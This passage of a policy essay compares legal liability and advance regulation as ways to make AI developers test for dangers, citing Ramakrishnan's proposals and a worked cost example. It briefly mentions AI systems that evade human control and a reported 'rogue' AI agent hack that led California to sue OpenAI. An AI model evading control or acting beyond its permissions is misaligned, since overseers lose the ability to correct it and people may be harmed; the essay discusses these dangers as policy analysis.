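Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could change liability to encourage testing. A developer that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it didn't take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or didn't hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators. A developer could also face penalties for not using a precaution that a comparable company used.

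The first of these could work with a small penalty. In the heating example with tripled damages for known flaws, testing costs the developer only 1 more than not testing. If courts added just over 10% to the damages when the developer hadn't tested, testing would cost less than not testing.

Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough for unfamiliar risks. Courts can penalise a company for skipping a standard test, but no standard tests exist for some of the most serious dangers, such as AI systems that evade human control. Society relies heavily on developers to investigate those dangers because they have most of the expertise and the newest models. If the prospect of lawsuits discourages them even slightly, the public may not learn of a danger until someone is hurt.

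Liability can also encourage recklessness in a company close to ruin. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion learns that it has caused $10 billion of harm. Its owners will lose everything unless it earns a great deal before the judgment. A rushed release with a one-in-ten chance of making $20 billion is then attractive to them, however much damage it might do otherwise. Both problems are reasons for the advance checks by officials or independent experts that Ramakrishnan favours.

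There is a good case for relying on liability rather than detailed rules. Regulators have to define a problem before it happens, and California's definition did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026. The state could still sue OpenAI under much older laws, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. Liability also leaves the choice of precautions to companies, which usually know more about their models than officials do. A detailed rulebook could be out of date within months, and large developers might shape it to suit themselves.

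The two sides agree that developers know the most, but draw opposite conclusions from it. Liability works well for harms a company already knows about, such as false claims about refunds. It is much weaker when the company would first have to look for the harm. An official can require a developer to search for harms, and let an outsider repeat the search, without knowing what either will find. This is easier than writing rules for how to build a safe model.

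Regulation needn't replace liability either. The duties in New York's law don't limit anyone's rights under other laws, and American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care, not a complete defence. Lawsuits can also undermine a compulsory test if its results lead to extra damages. If an inspector made the heating developer run its test, the threat of triple damages would still push it to make the wasteful repair. If the developer could avoid the extra damages by reporting the result, society's cost would fall from 11 to 8, and the building owners could still claim for every burst pipe.
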